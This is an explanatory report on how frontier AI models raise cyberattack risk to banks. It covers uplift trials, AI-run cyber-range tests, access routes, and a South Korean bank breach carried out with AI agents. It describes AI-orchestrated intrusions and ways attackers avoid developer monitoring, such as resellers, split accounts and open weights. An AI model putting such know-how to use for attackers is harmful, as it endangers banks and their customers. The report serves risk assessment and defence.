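# How widely available frontier AI models change the threat to banks, and how far access controls reduce it

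## Attackers, banks and the ways a model reaches its users

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies train them to write software, among other things, and a model that writes code well can also find mistakes in other people's code, including some that let intruders in. Banks, payment systems and their suppliers all run on software, so it matters how much these models increase the danger to banks, and how far developers can reduce it by choosing who may use a model and under what checks.

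Both issues became urgent for governments in April 2026. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had taken a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to eleven outside partners for defensive work, of which JPMorgan Chase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

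On the same day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned; Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026) cites its own source as saying that the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking steps to defend their systems.

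"Urgent" may overstate the meeting, since many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event and none of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to a financial institution. But regulators class every bank on the list as systemically important, and some of the people who spoke to Bloomberg took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces part of Bessent's concern to payment rails, the networks that carry money between banks. Bankers feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money.

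By the following week, Morgan Stanley and BNY were testing the model. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* quotes an unnamed senior executive at a large bank in Europe who was still asking Anthropic to let them see it. The executive said the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, but that it was "too early to know".

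### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's speed, scale or chance of success from using a model, compared with the tools the attacker would otherwise use. A model may answer a dangerous question perfectly and still provide no uplift if the person asking could have found the same answer with a search engine.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

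U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and 5 means that people do five times as well with it. If they could not do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning, because the model has turned someone harmless into a possible threat. The ratio does not show how often people succeed, which a bank would want to know. Going from one success in 1,000 attempts to five gives U = 5, and so does going from 100 to 500, so a bank needs the two underlying rates as well as the ratio.

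An attacker's success rate, speed and scale can change independently. A hypothetical criminal group might make 20 attempts to break into banks in a year, spend two weeks on each, and get in once.

- If a model doubles the odds of each attempt, the group gets in twice. That is uplift in success.
- If the model cuts each attempt from two weeks to two days and the group makes no more attempts than before, it still gets in once. The bank, however, has two days to notice and respond where it used to have two weeks. That is uplift in speed.
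- If the model lets the group make 100 attempts at the old odds, it gets in five times. That is uplift in scale.

The effects of better odds and more attempts multiply, so an attacker whose odds of success double from 5% to 10% and who makes 100 attempts will average ten break-ins. Attackers who work faster often spend the time they save on more targets, and an estimate should then count that saving only once, as either speed or scale.

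*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds the same idea into a model of yearly damage. The model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. The paper also separates out "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. This may matter a good deal for banks, because a group that once attacked only small firms could start attacking a large lender without any increase in the number of attackers or attempts.

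How much a model appears to add to the threat can depend heavily on the baseline. Murray and colleagues start from a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, which suits the question of how much AI as a whole has raised the danger. A developer deciding whether to release one more model needs a baseline that includes every other model an attacker could use instead. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks within weeks. Mythos Preview might therefore add a great deal for an attacker who had only a search engine, but it would add much less for one who already had GPT-5.5.

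### Flaws, fixes and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do things its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw. A patch is the software maker's fix, which protects a bank only once someone installs it on the bank's machines. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists.

One of the zero-days that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many organisations use it to run firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic reported it, and the maintainers have patched it. Attackers often do not need zero-days, though, because a publicly known flaw works just as well on a machine whose owner has not yet applied the patch.

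An agent is a model set up to run commands and use tools over many steps with little human direction. A chatbot can explain a step, but the user has to carry it out, see what went wrong and ask again, whereas an agent does all of this itself. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cyber attacks suit agents unusually well because they proceed in stages, each stage produces machine-readable text such as logs and error messages, and the agent can tell immediately from each result what to try next. Defenders can use agents in the same way to look for intruders and repair flaws.

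### Four tiers of attacker

How much a model helps its user depends on what the user lacked. RAND, an American research organisation, grades hacking operations on a five-step scale according to their staff, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale. The table compares four skill tiers with that scale.

| Skill tier | Usual aims | Resources for one operation, after RAND | What usually holds it back |
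|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Profit, notoriety, ideology | At most one person for several days, with up to $1,000 | Knowledge |
| Technically trained non-specialists | The same | Between the novice's resources and those of one security professional working for several weeks with up to $10,000 | Experience of real attacks, and time |
| Organised criminal groups | Money, mainly through fraud and ransomware (locking a victim's data and demanding payment) | Ten experienced professionals for several months, with up to $1 million | Skilled staff |
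| State-backed teams | Espionage, disruption, strategic advantage | From 100 people for a year with $10 million to 1,000 people for several years with $1 billion | Specialists' time, which goes to the highest priorities |

RAND's tiers fit attackers only loosely, because RAND grades operations, and a state team may spend very little effort on a minor target. The second tier covers people such as programmers and network administrators who understand computers but have never broken into one. A lone professional hacker falls between that tier and the criminal groups. Employees who turn against their bank also fit the table badly. RAND places them beside crime syndicates because stopping them takes a similar investment, but they have access and often no special skill.

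Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe the old "script kiddie", who could not exploit even a known vulnerability without code from a more skilled programmer. An agent can now write that code on demand and run it, which helps with what novices lack most, knowledge. However, Aldasoro and colleagues point to a black market in stolen passwords, zero-days and ready-made hacking tools, where a novice with some money could already buy part of what a model provides.

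Cheaper models make cost a weaker barrier to attackers. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that computing for one full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. The cost on Mythos Preview exceeds the $1,000 budget that RAND allows an amateur, but the cost on the cheapest models is well below it. Cheap models are also less capable, so a low price for an attempt does not mean a good chance of success.

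Criminal groups are limited by how many people they have. A team of ten professionals that needs months for each victim must choose its victims carefully, and an agent that takes over part of the work lets the team attack more of them. State-backed teams can already break into most places they care enough about, so models probably help them mainly by letting them run more operations at once. Across nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that models did not consistently help either the weakest or the strongest attackers most, though they warn against relying on their exact numbers.

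### Why banks are exposed

Banks have long drawn a disproportionate share of cyberattacks. World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) reports, citing the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that nearly one-fifth of reported cyber incidents over two decades affected financial firms, causing them $12 billion in direct losses. That is a modest sum for a whole industry over twenty years, and banks are known for defending themselves better than most sectors. However, four features of banking mean that a bad year could be much worse than the average.

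Many banks still run old software whose designers gave little thought to security and which is hard to improve now. Replacing or even patching it is slow, for reasons set out in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. A bank must keep its services running, and its regulators require it to test changes before making them. It also has to wait for vendors to supply some patches and for volunteer maintainers of open-source software to supply others. Attackers have no such procedures to follow, and the ESRB expects the time available for patching to shrink from weeks to hours.

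Banks also share cloud companies, software packages and payment networks, so a single flaw may let attackers into many banks at once. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, consider this a bigger concern for financial stability than any new type of attack. Aldasoro and colleagues observe that a bank that pays to find a flaw in shared software bears the whole cost while every other user benefits, so each bank is likely to search less than would be good for all of them.

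A bank also cannot operate for long without connections to customers, card networks and other banks, and trouble at one bank can lead to a missed payment at another. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) warns that extreme losses from a cyber incident could strain banks' funding and raise doubts about their solvency.

Finally, attackers can steal money directly from a bank, whereas designs stolen from a manufacturer need a buyer. Once a bank accepts an attacker's payment order as genuine, the attacker has the money and may pass it through several other accounts before anyone checks.

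### How a model reaches its users

Attackers and banks get models through the same few routes, and the route largely determines how much of their use the developer can see and what access it can withdraw.

| Route | What the developer can see | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Public product, such as a chat or coding application | The account, the requests and the answers | The account, though the user may open another |
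| Programming interface, through which a customer's own software sends requests | The paying customer and its traffic, but often not the person using the customer's software | The customer's access |
| Trusted access, which gives checked users a model with fewer restrictions | The user's checked identity and stated purpose, along with the traffic | The extra permissions alone, or all access |
| Reseller, usually a cloud company | What the contract with the reseller allows | Supply through the reseller, or one customer with the reseller's help |
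| Open weights, the trained parameters of a model for anyone to download | Nothing that happens on the user's own machines | Nothing after the download |

Even on the first two routes, the developer has only a partial view of the traffic. Some business contracts limit how much of it the developer may store, and an attacker can split a job among several accounts so that each shows only part of it. Where the developer does see the traffic, it can run safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous.

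Trusted access is usually a permission added to another access route. Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview through the company's own API or through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the Amazon version on launch day. When a model is sold through a reseller, the developer and the reseller share the work of vetting customers and monitoring their use, and each may assume the other has done it.

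Developers can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on machines they or their resellers control, from all users at once. According to the ESRB, Anthropic suspended the affected models for all customers in mid-2026, citing US export controls. Banks that had been using the models to find flaws in their own systems also lost access. Access later resumed, and in October Anthropic moved the existing partners into a new programme with three tiers of trusted access. A suspension blocks further requests but doesn't remove exploits that users have already saved.

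Developers cannot cut off access to open-weight models in this way. The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, notes that people who run a model on their own computers share no data with its developer, which appeals to banks with confidential records but also makes misuse harder to monitor. The French company Mistral released one such model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also modify their copy, including the training that makes it refuse requests. Some run open models on rented cloud machines, where the cloud company at least knows who is paying and can close the account, but the customer can take the same file to another provider.

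## Measuring how much a model helps attackers of different skill

Researchers measure uplift, the help a model gives an attacker, in three main ways. Some give a model to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare how the two halves do at hacking tasks. Others compare competition teams that use AI with teams that do not. Government testers usually have the model attack a practice network alone. The results differ widely. In a trial with 2025 chatbots, almost nobody finished the harder tasks with or without help, while by December 2026 the strongest models were taking over a well-protected practice network every time they completed a run. That gap reflects both real progress and the way the tests work.

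### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. The researchers recruit volunteers and group them by skill, for example into novices and people with technical training. Within each group, they randomly assign some people to use the model and the rest to use only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone attempts the same tasks under the same time limit. The researchers then compare how many people finished with and without the model, and how long those who finished took.

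Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or better with computers than those who don't, and would then do better even without it. It spreads such people roughly evenly between the two groups, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the model. Sorting participants by skill before assigning them gives a separate uplift figure for each skill level.

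The tasks are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text called the flag. An attack chain is a series of challenges in which the player must solve each one to reach the next, and it is closer to a real break-in than a single challenge.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials in hacking, biology and other fields. Half of the trials they discussed had 110 participants or fewer. Professional criminals do not volunteer for these trials, so students or security staff have to take their place. Participants' experience with AI also matters. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected AI to give little help to someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months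 of practice.

It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI, since anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot in another tab. If a model raised completion rates by 18 percentage points and a fifth of the control group secretly used one, the trial would show a gain of only about 14 points. The model may change during the trial too. A researcher planning a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing many more requests after an update.

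These problems mostly make a model look less helpful than it is, but others make it look more helpful. Volunteers know whether they have a model, and those who do may try harder because they expect to succeed. Practice machines may also be easier to break into than real ones.

### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned RAND to run a trial of this kind. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 157 people attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

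For whole attack chains, the differences between novices and technical participants were generally too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

How much can chance explain of those 18 points? The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 15 of the first group finished and 8 of the second. That is a gain of 18 points, and it rests on seven people. The standard error, a measure of how far the result would wander if RAND repeated the trial with new volunteers, is

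SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares who finished with and without AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. Here it comes to about 10 points. The usual 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way, so the true gain could lie anywhere from −2 to +38 points. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting an 18-point gain from this starting rate, RAND would have needed about 100 novices in each half, more people than the whole trial had.

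The completion rate without AI affects both the range and the uplift ratio. If 2 of the 39 novices without AI had finished and 9 of those with it, the gain would again be 18 points, but the range would run from about 3 to 33 points, narrowly excluding zero. The uplift ratio would be 4.5, compared with 1.9 in the first example.

The claim that novices gained more than technical people is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain gains, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical people. With 39 technical participants in each half and about 50% of them finishing, the range for that difference would be −17 to +43 points. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for higher uplift among novices as limited.

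The trial is more informative about the hard chains. If none of 39 novices with a chatbot finished a chain, their true success rate on it was probably below 8%. So a 2025 chatbot did not turn novices into capable intruders in the hours they had, though the trial was too small to show whether it helped them a little.

AI helped novices more on the first questions of a chain than on later ones, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to a mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. The effect of motivation makes it harder for researchers to isolate what the model can do, but a bank should probably count it, because a beginner who would have given up after an hour is a threat if a chatbot keeps them going. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

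Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants. Neither speed-up was statistically significant, and both figures exclude participants who failed.

The chatbots also refused some requests, which slowed participants down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. It is hard to say how many more would have finished without refusals, because RAND randomised access to AI but not refusals. People who got further into an attack probably made more dangerous requests, so simply comparing people who met refusals with those who didn't could even make refusals look helpful to attackers.

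### The same challenges with 2026 agents

RAND published the trial in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, reported testing Claude Code on the same challenges with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code is an Anthropic product that lets a model run commands on the user's computer. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot.

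The retest used newer models and gave them tools to act for themselves, whereas the chatbots in the trial could only advise. It's impossible to tell from the result how much each change contributed. The tools alone may explain much of the result, since a novice who carries out a chatbot's advice by hand can make a mistake at every step.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. But the researchers ran the agents themselves in the retest, so no novices were tested. Their prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and they intervened only when a process hung, which is good evidence that the agent's skill did not come from the person running it.

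The person still mattered in smaller ways. A researcher knows that each challenge has a solution, so they keep going when an agent seems stuck. They can also tell a hung process from a slow one. In one case, a model built on a different model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money, so at least one result slightly overstates the agent's ability. These effects seem too small to reverse the finding for a practice challenge. I would not expect a beginner to need eight hours for something that takes an agent less than one.

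Attacking a bank is much harder than breaking into a practice machine. The challenges supplied a vulnerable target and a clear goal, and nobody was defending the target. An unskilled criminal has to find a target, reach it over a network, avoid detection and turn access into money. The researchers think many unpatched systems may already be open to unskilled attackers, or will be very soon. That is plausible for a small business with an old server on the internet, but for a bank it depends on whether the attacker can complete the other steps, which the researchers did not test. They call for future tests with active defenders, but warn that such tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

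### Do experts gain more than beginners?

A November 2025 competition seems to contradict the idea that AI helps beginners most. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over three days. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large productivity gains for the experienced teams, while the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in loops.

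The headline finding in Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* holds only for speed. The gain in speed from using AI grows towards the top of the ranking, but the advantage in the share of challenges solved shrinks.

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams ÷ solve rate of human teams | How much faster AI teams were |
|---|---|---|
| All that attempted a challenge | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 40–70% |
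| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% |

Solve rates have a ceiling. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so AI could not have raised its score, and the best AI team solved 32. A weak team that solves two challenges has plenty of room to improve. Speed has no such ceiling, and a team that already solves nearly everything can improve only by getting faster.

The speed figures may understate how much AI helps weaker teams, because Hack The Box took the median time only among teams that solved each challenge. If AI lets many weak teams solve a challenge they would otherwise have failed, they now count as slow solvers and lengthen the median time for AI teams, even though every one of them has improved. This could partly explain the modest 43% among all teams and its contrast with the figure for elite teams.

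Self-selection probably matters more. RAND randomly assigned who got AI, whereas teams in this competition chose whether to use an agent. Connecting an agent takes effort and knowledge, which may have kept out casual players. Among human-only teams that attempted a challenge, 54% solved nothing, compared with 27% of the AI teams. Some of those human-only teams may have just looked around and left. If so, the 3.2 ratio partly reflects differences in commitment, and giving AI to the uncommitted teams would not have tripled their score.

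Hack The Box's "top 5%" also differs from RAND's skill groups, which describe what people could do before the trial. Hack The Box sorted teams by their rank in the competition itself, so a team's group depended on how well its agent was built as well as on its members' skill. If the company ranked the AI teams separately, its top 5% contained only six teams.

The size of the gain also depended on the tasks. AI teams solved 2.4 times as many of the very easy challenges as human teams did, 3.89 times as many of the medium ones and 2.97 times as many of the hard ones. Across subjects, the ratio ranged from 1.68 in forensics (reconstructing what happened on a machine) to 5.15 in secure coding, so a competition with more forensics would have produced a smaller average. RAND's attack chains, by contrast, required people to complete each step before attempting the next, so a single gap in a novice's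 knowledge could make the whole attempt fail.

The two results therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest, because AI may let weaker attackers do things they otherwise couldn't while mainly saving time for strong ones. A criminal group that works four times as fast could be a greater threat to a bank than a beginner who solves a few more puzzles. But the fourfold figure comes from a handful of self-selected teams, so it would be unwise to use it directly in a threat estimate.

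### Testing the model alone

AISI has tested models on hacking since 2023, mostly without a human partner. It can repeat these tests for each new model within weeks, whereas a trial with people requires recruiting participants again. Its short tasks have four levels, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines by the experience a person would need to complete them. The lowest level suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

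Models progressed through these levels quickly. Their success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by DSIT, the UK ministry responsible for AISI. No model had completed an expert task before 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

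Later that month AISI scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the same comparison, so both newer models were clearly ahead of the ones before them. The two scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5, so they don't reliably show which of the two was better at hacking.

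Short tasks test one skill at a time. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many machines, because public capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

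A test that counts only complete takeovers would score an attempt that gets through 22 steps as a failure, even though the attacker may already have reached valuable data. The average number of steps completed can overstate the threat, because one step that a model cannot pass may stop the whole operation.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88% on The Last Ones and from about 7% to 65% on Cooling Tower. The later version may well be better than the earlier one, but these counts alone don't prove it.

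The table puts this spring baseline beside the results that AISI announced on 1 December for Zero Energy, a harder range.

| Month in 2026 | Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Expert tasks | Mythos Preview | 73%, then 68.6% |
| April | Expert tasks | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs |
| April and May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 runs, then 3 of 10 |
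| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 runs |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

### When a test becomes too easy

AISI also expresses progress as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, even a careful trial can be out of date by the time it is published. The horizon would have grown almost fourfold between August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial came out, and May 2026, when RAND published the results.

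Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the trend, and AISI could no longer measure how far. The suite has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a tight cap on how much text it could process. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Two models that both score close to 100% on a "saturated" test like this may differ greatly in what they could do to a real network.

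More teams are also reaching the maximum score in human competitions. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 15 teams solved every challenge in its 2026 business contest, up from three in 2025, though the challenges changed between the two years.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's only unfinished run ended because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

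Results from a single range can make progress look more sudden than it is. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on 226 challenges of varying difficulty that use real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a large improvement in a few months, but the older model was already dangerous and the newer one still failed most of the challenges. Irregular, a security testing company, worked with OpenAI on this evaluation.

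### Practice networks and defended ones

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. A bank could reasonably have replied that its own network was very different.

Zero Energy weakens that reply. The range has separate zones for office work, administration and research, it encrypts or signs internal traffic, and its machines run automated protection software. AISI planted no route through it, so the models had to find their own, which they did by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the simulated network may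 be more secure than many real ones.

Still, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. No security staff or AI system watched the network or responded to the attack. The testers had switched off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems.

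For a bank, the missing security team is probably the most important of these. A typical run lasted 15 hours, and a good team might notice an intruder long before that. An agent that had to hide would have to work differently, perhaps more slowly, and the Zero Energy results don't show how well it would do. Haigh said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

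Although the test may have been too easy for attackers in other respects, the lack of old systems may have made it too hard, because many banks have old software that is much harder to protect than anything in a newly built range.

### From a model's score to a person's uplift

Uplift depends on what the user could do without the model, so AISI's tests of models working alone don't measure it. They can still give a rough lower limit on how well a user would do with the model, because a user who can hand a whole task to an agent should do at least as well as either would alone.

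If an agent succeeds in 60% of attempts on a network, a novice who would succeed 1% of the time without it gains 59 percentage points. A professional who would succeed half the time gains at least 10, and possibly much more if the two work well together. In the ratio used earlier, the uplift is 60 for the novice and at least 1.2 for the professional. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate why agents help novices more than chatbots did. Unlike a chatbot's help, an agent's depends little on the user's own skill.

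The calculation assumes that the user can reach the target, give the agent a sensible goal and keep it running. Novices are likely to fail to reach the target more often than technically trained people, who may therefore gain more in practice. Organised criminals can often get that access themselves, and an agent that works unattended for 15 hours frees their scarce staff for other work. The effect on state-backed teams is the hardest to judge because no trial recruits them. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks a human steering the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results, which suggests that experts can still add to what the agent does alone.

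The calculation also assumes that the agent will not refuse requests. AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards disabled to measure what the models could do. That setting is right for judging what would happen if the safeguards failed or somebody obtained an unrestricted version, but it overstates the help a member of the public can get from an ordinary account, where classifiers may block requests. RAND's first trial had the opposite bias, because its participants faced refusals that a determined criminal might avoid by using another model.

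RAND's retest falls in between. The agents ran in a commercial product and solved every challenge with plain requests, so the product's safeguards in spring 2026 did not prevent this kind of work. But practice challenges are a normal part of security training, and a developer might allow them while blocking the same actions against a bank. Measuring what a novice can do with a current agent would require a test in which novices use one, with its public safeguards on, to attack a defended network. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

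## Reading the evidence from AI-assisted break-ins at banks

Uplift trials can compare people who have a model with people who don't, but the participants don't have to get past a bank's security staff. Attackers in real break-ins do face real defences, but nobody can rerun the attack without AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe* cites an IBM finding that a quarter of malicious data breaches at 602 organisations in the year to February 2026 involved AI. Some of those breaches could have happened without it, so the figure doesn't show what a bank needs to know, which is how many would have failed, taken longer or done less damage if the attackers had used their ordinary tools.

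### Six questions for every incident

Asking the same six questions about each attack helps to separate what the AI contributed from everything else.

1. Who attacked, and which skill tier did they belong to before they used AI?
2. Which models did the attackers use, and how did they get access? This determines which company, if any, could have seen the activity or stopped it.
3. What did the AI do? It may have answered questions, written code or run much of the attack itself.
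4. What did the attackers take? News reports often mix up people, records and institutions, and sometimes count targets as victims.
5. How did the attack come to light? Evidence from a bank's own alarms differs from evidence in files that the attacker forgot to hide.
6. What would probably have happened without AI?

Counting the attackers' methods is not enough to answer the third question. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score to an espionage campaign that used about as many methods as medium-risk attackers do, because an AI agent had coordinated the attack. According to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group aimed the campaign at about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of it.

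The sixth question never has a certain answer. The best evidence is the same attacker's record before they began using AI. If that is unavailable, it helps to know whether other criminals had already exploited similar weaknesses without AI, and whether the attackers continued with their own tools when a model didn't help. The answer may differ for success, speed and scale, so each is worth asking about separately.

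### The South Korean breaches

A data breach at Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest banks, came to light on 30 September 2026. Within days six more financial firms had reported breaches, and the authorities found the same attacking internet address at all seven, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and attacked less protected ones, such as platforms for sales staff.

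CrowdStrike, an American security company, published its findings about the attacker on 7 October. According to The Paypers, it had found folders containing records of AI sessions, which the attacker had left open to the internet. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Part of the evidence was ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. The attacker's Chinese-language prompts are better evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX.

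The attacker's skill is much harder to judge. In one session the user asked for a résumé presenting them as a security researcher. They first entered a birth date that would make them 19 and then gave their age as 26, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reports that a man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. The user also asked where people usually sell stolen Korean data. An experienced seller of such data would have known, so this person may have been new to the Korean market, though not necessarily to hacking.

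Police have not established whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. By 8 October they had identified 28 internet addresses, most of them used to hide the attacker's tracks, and were still considering both possibilities. On 21 October they referred the case to a new agency for serious crimes, which declined to open an investigation, so the case stayed with the police.

ARTEX has no model of its own. The attacker connected it mainly to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, probably through a reseller or another go-between, in which case DeepSeek may not have known who the user was. Infosecurity Magazine also lists Anthropic's Claude among the attacker's tools. However, CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used Claude Code with other companies' models, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI), so the use of Claude Code doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

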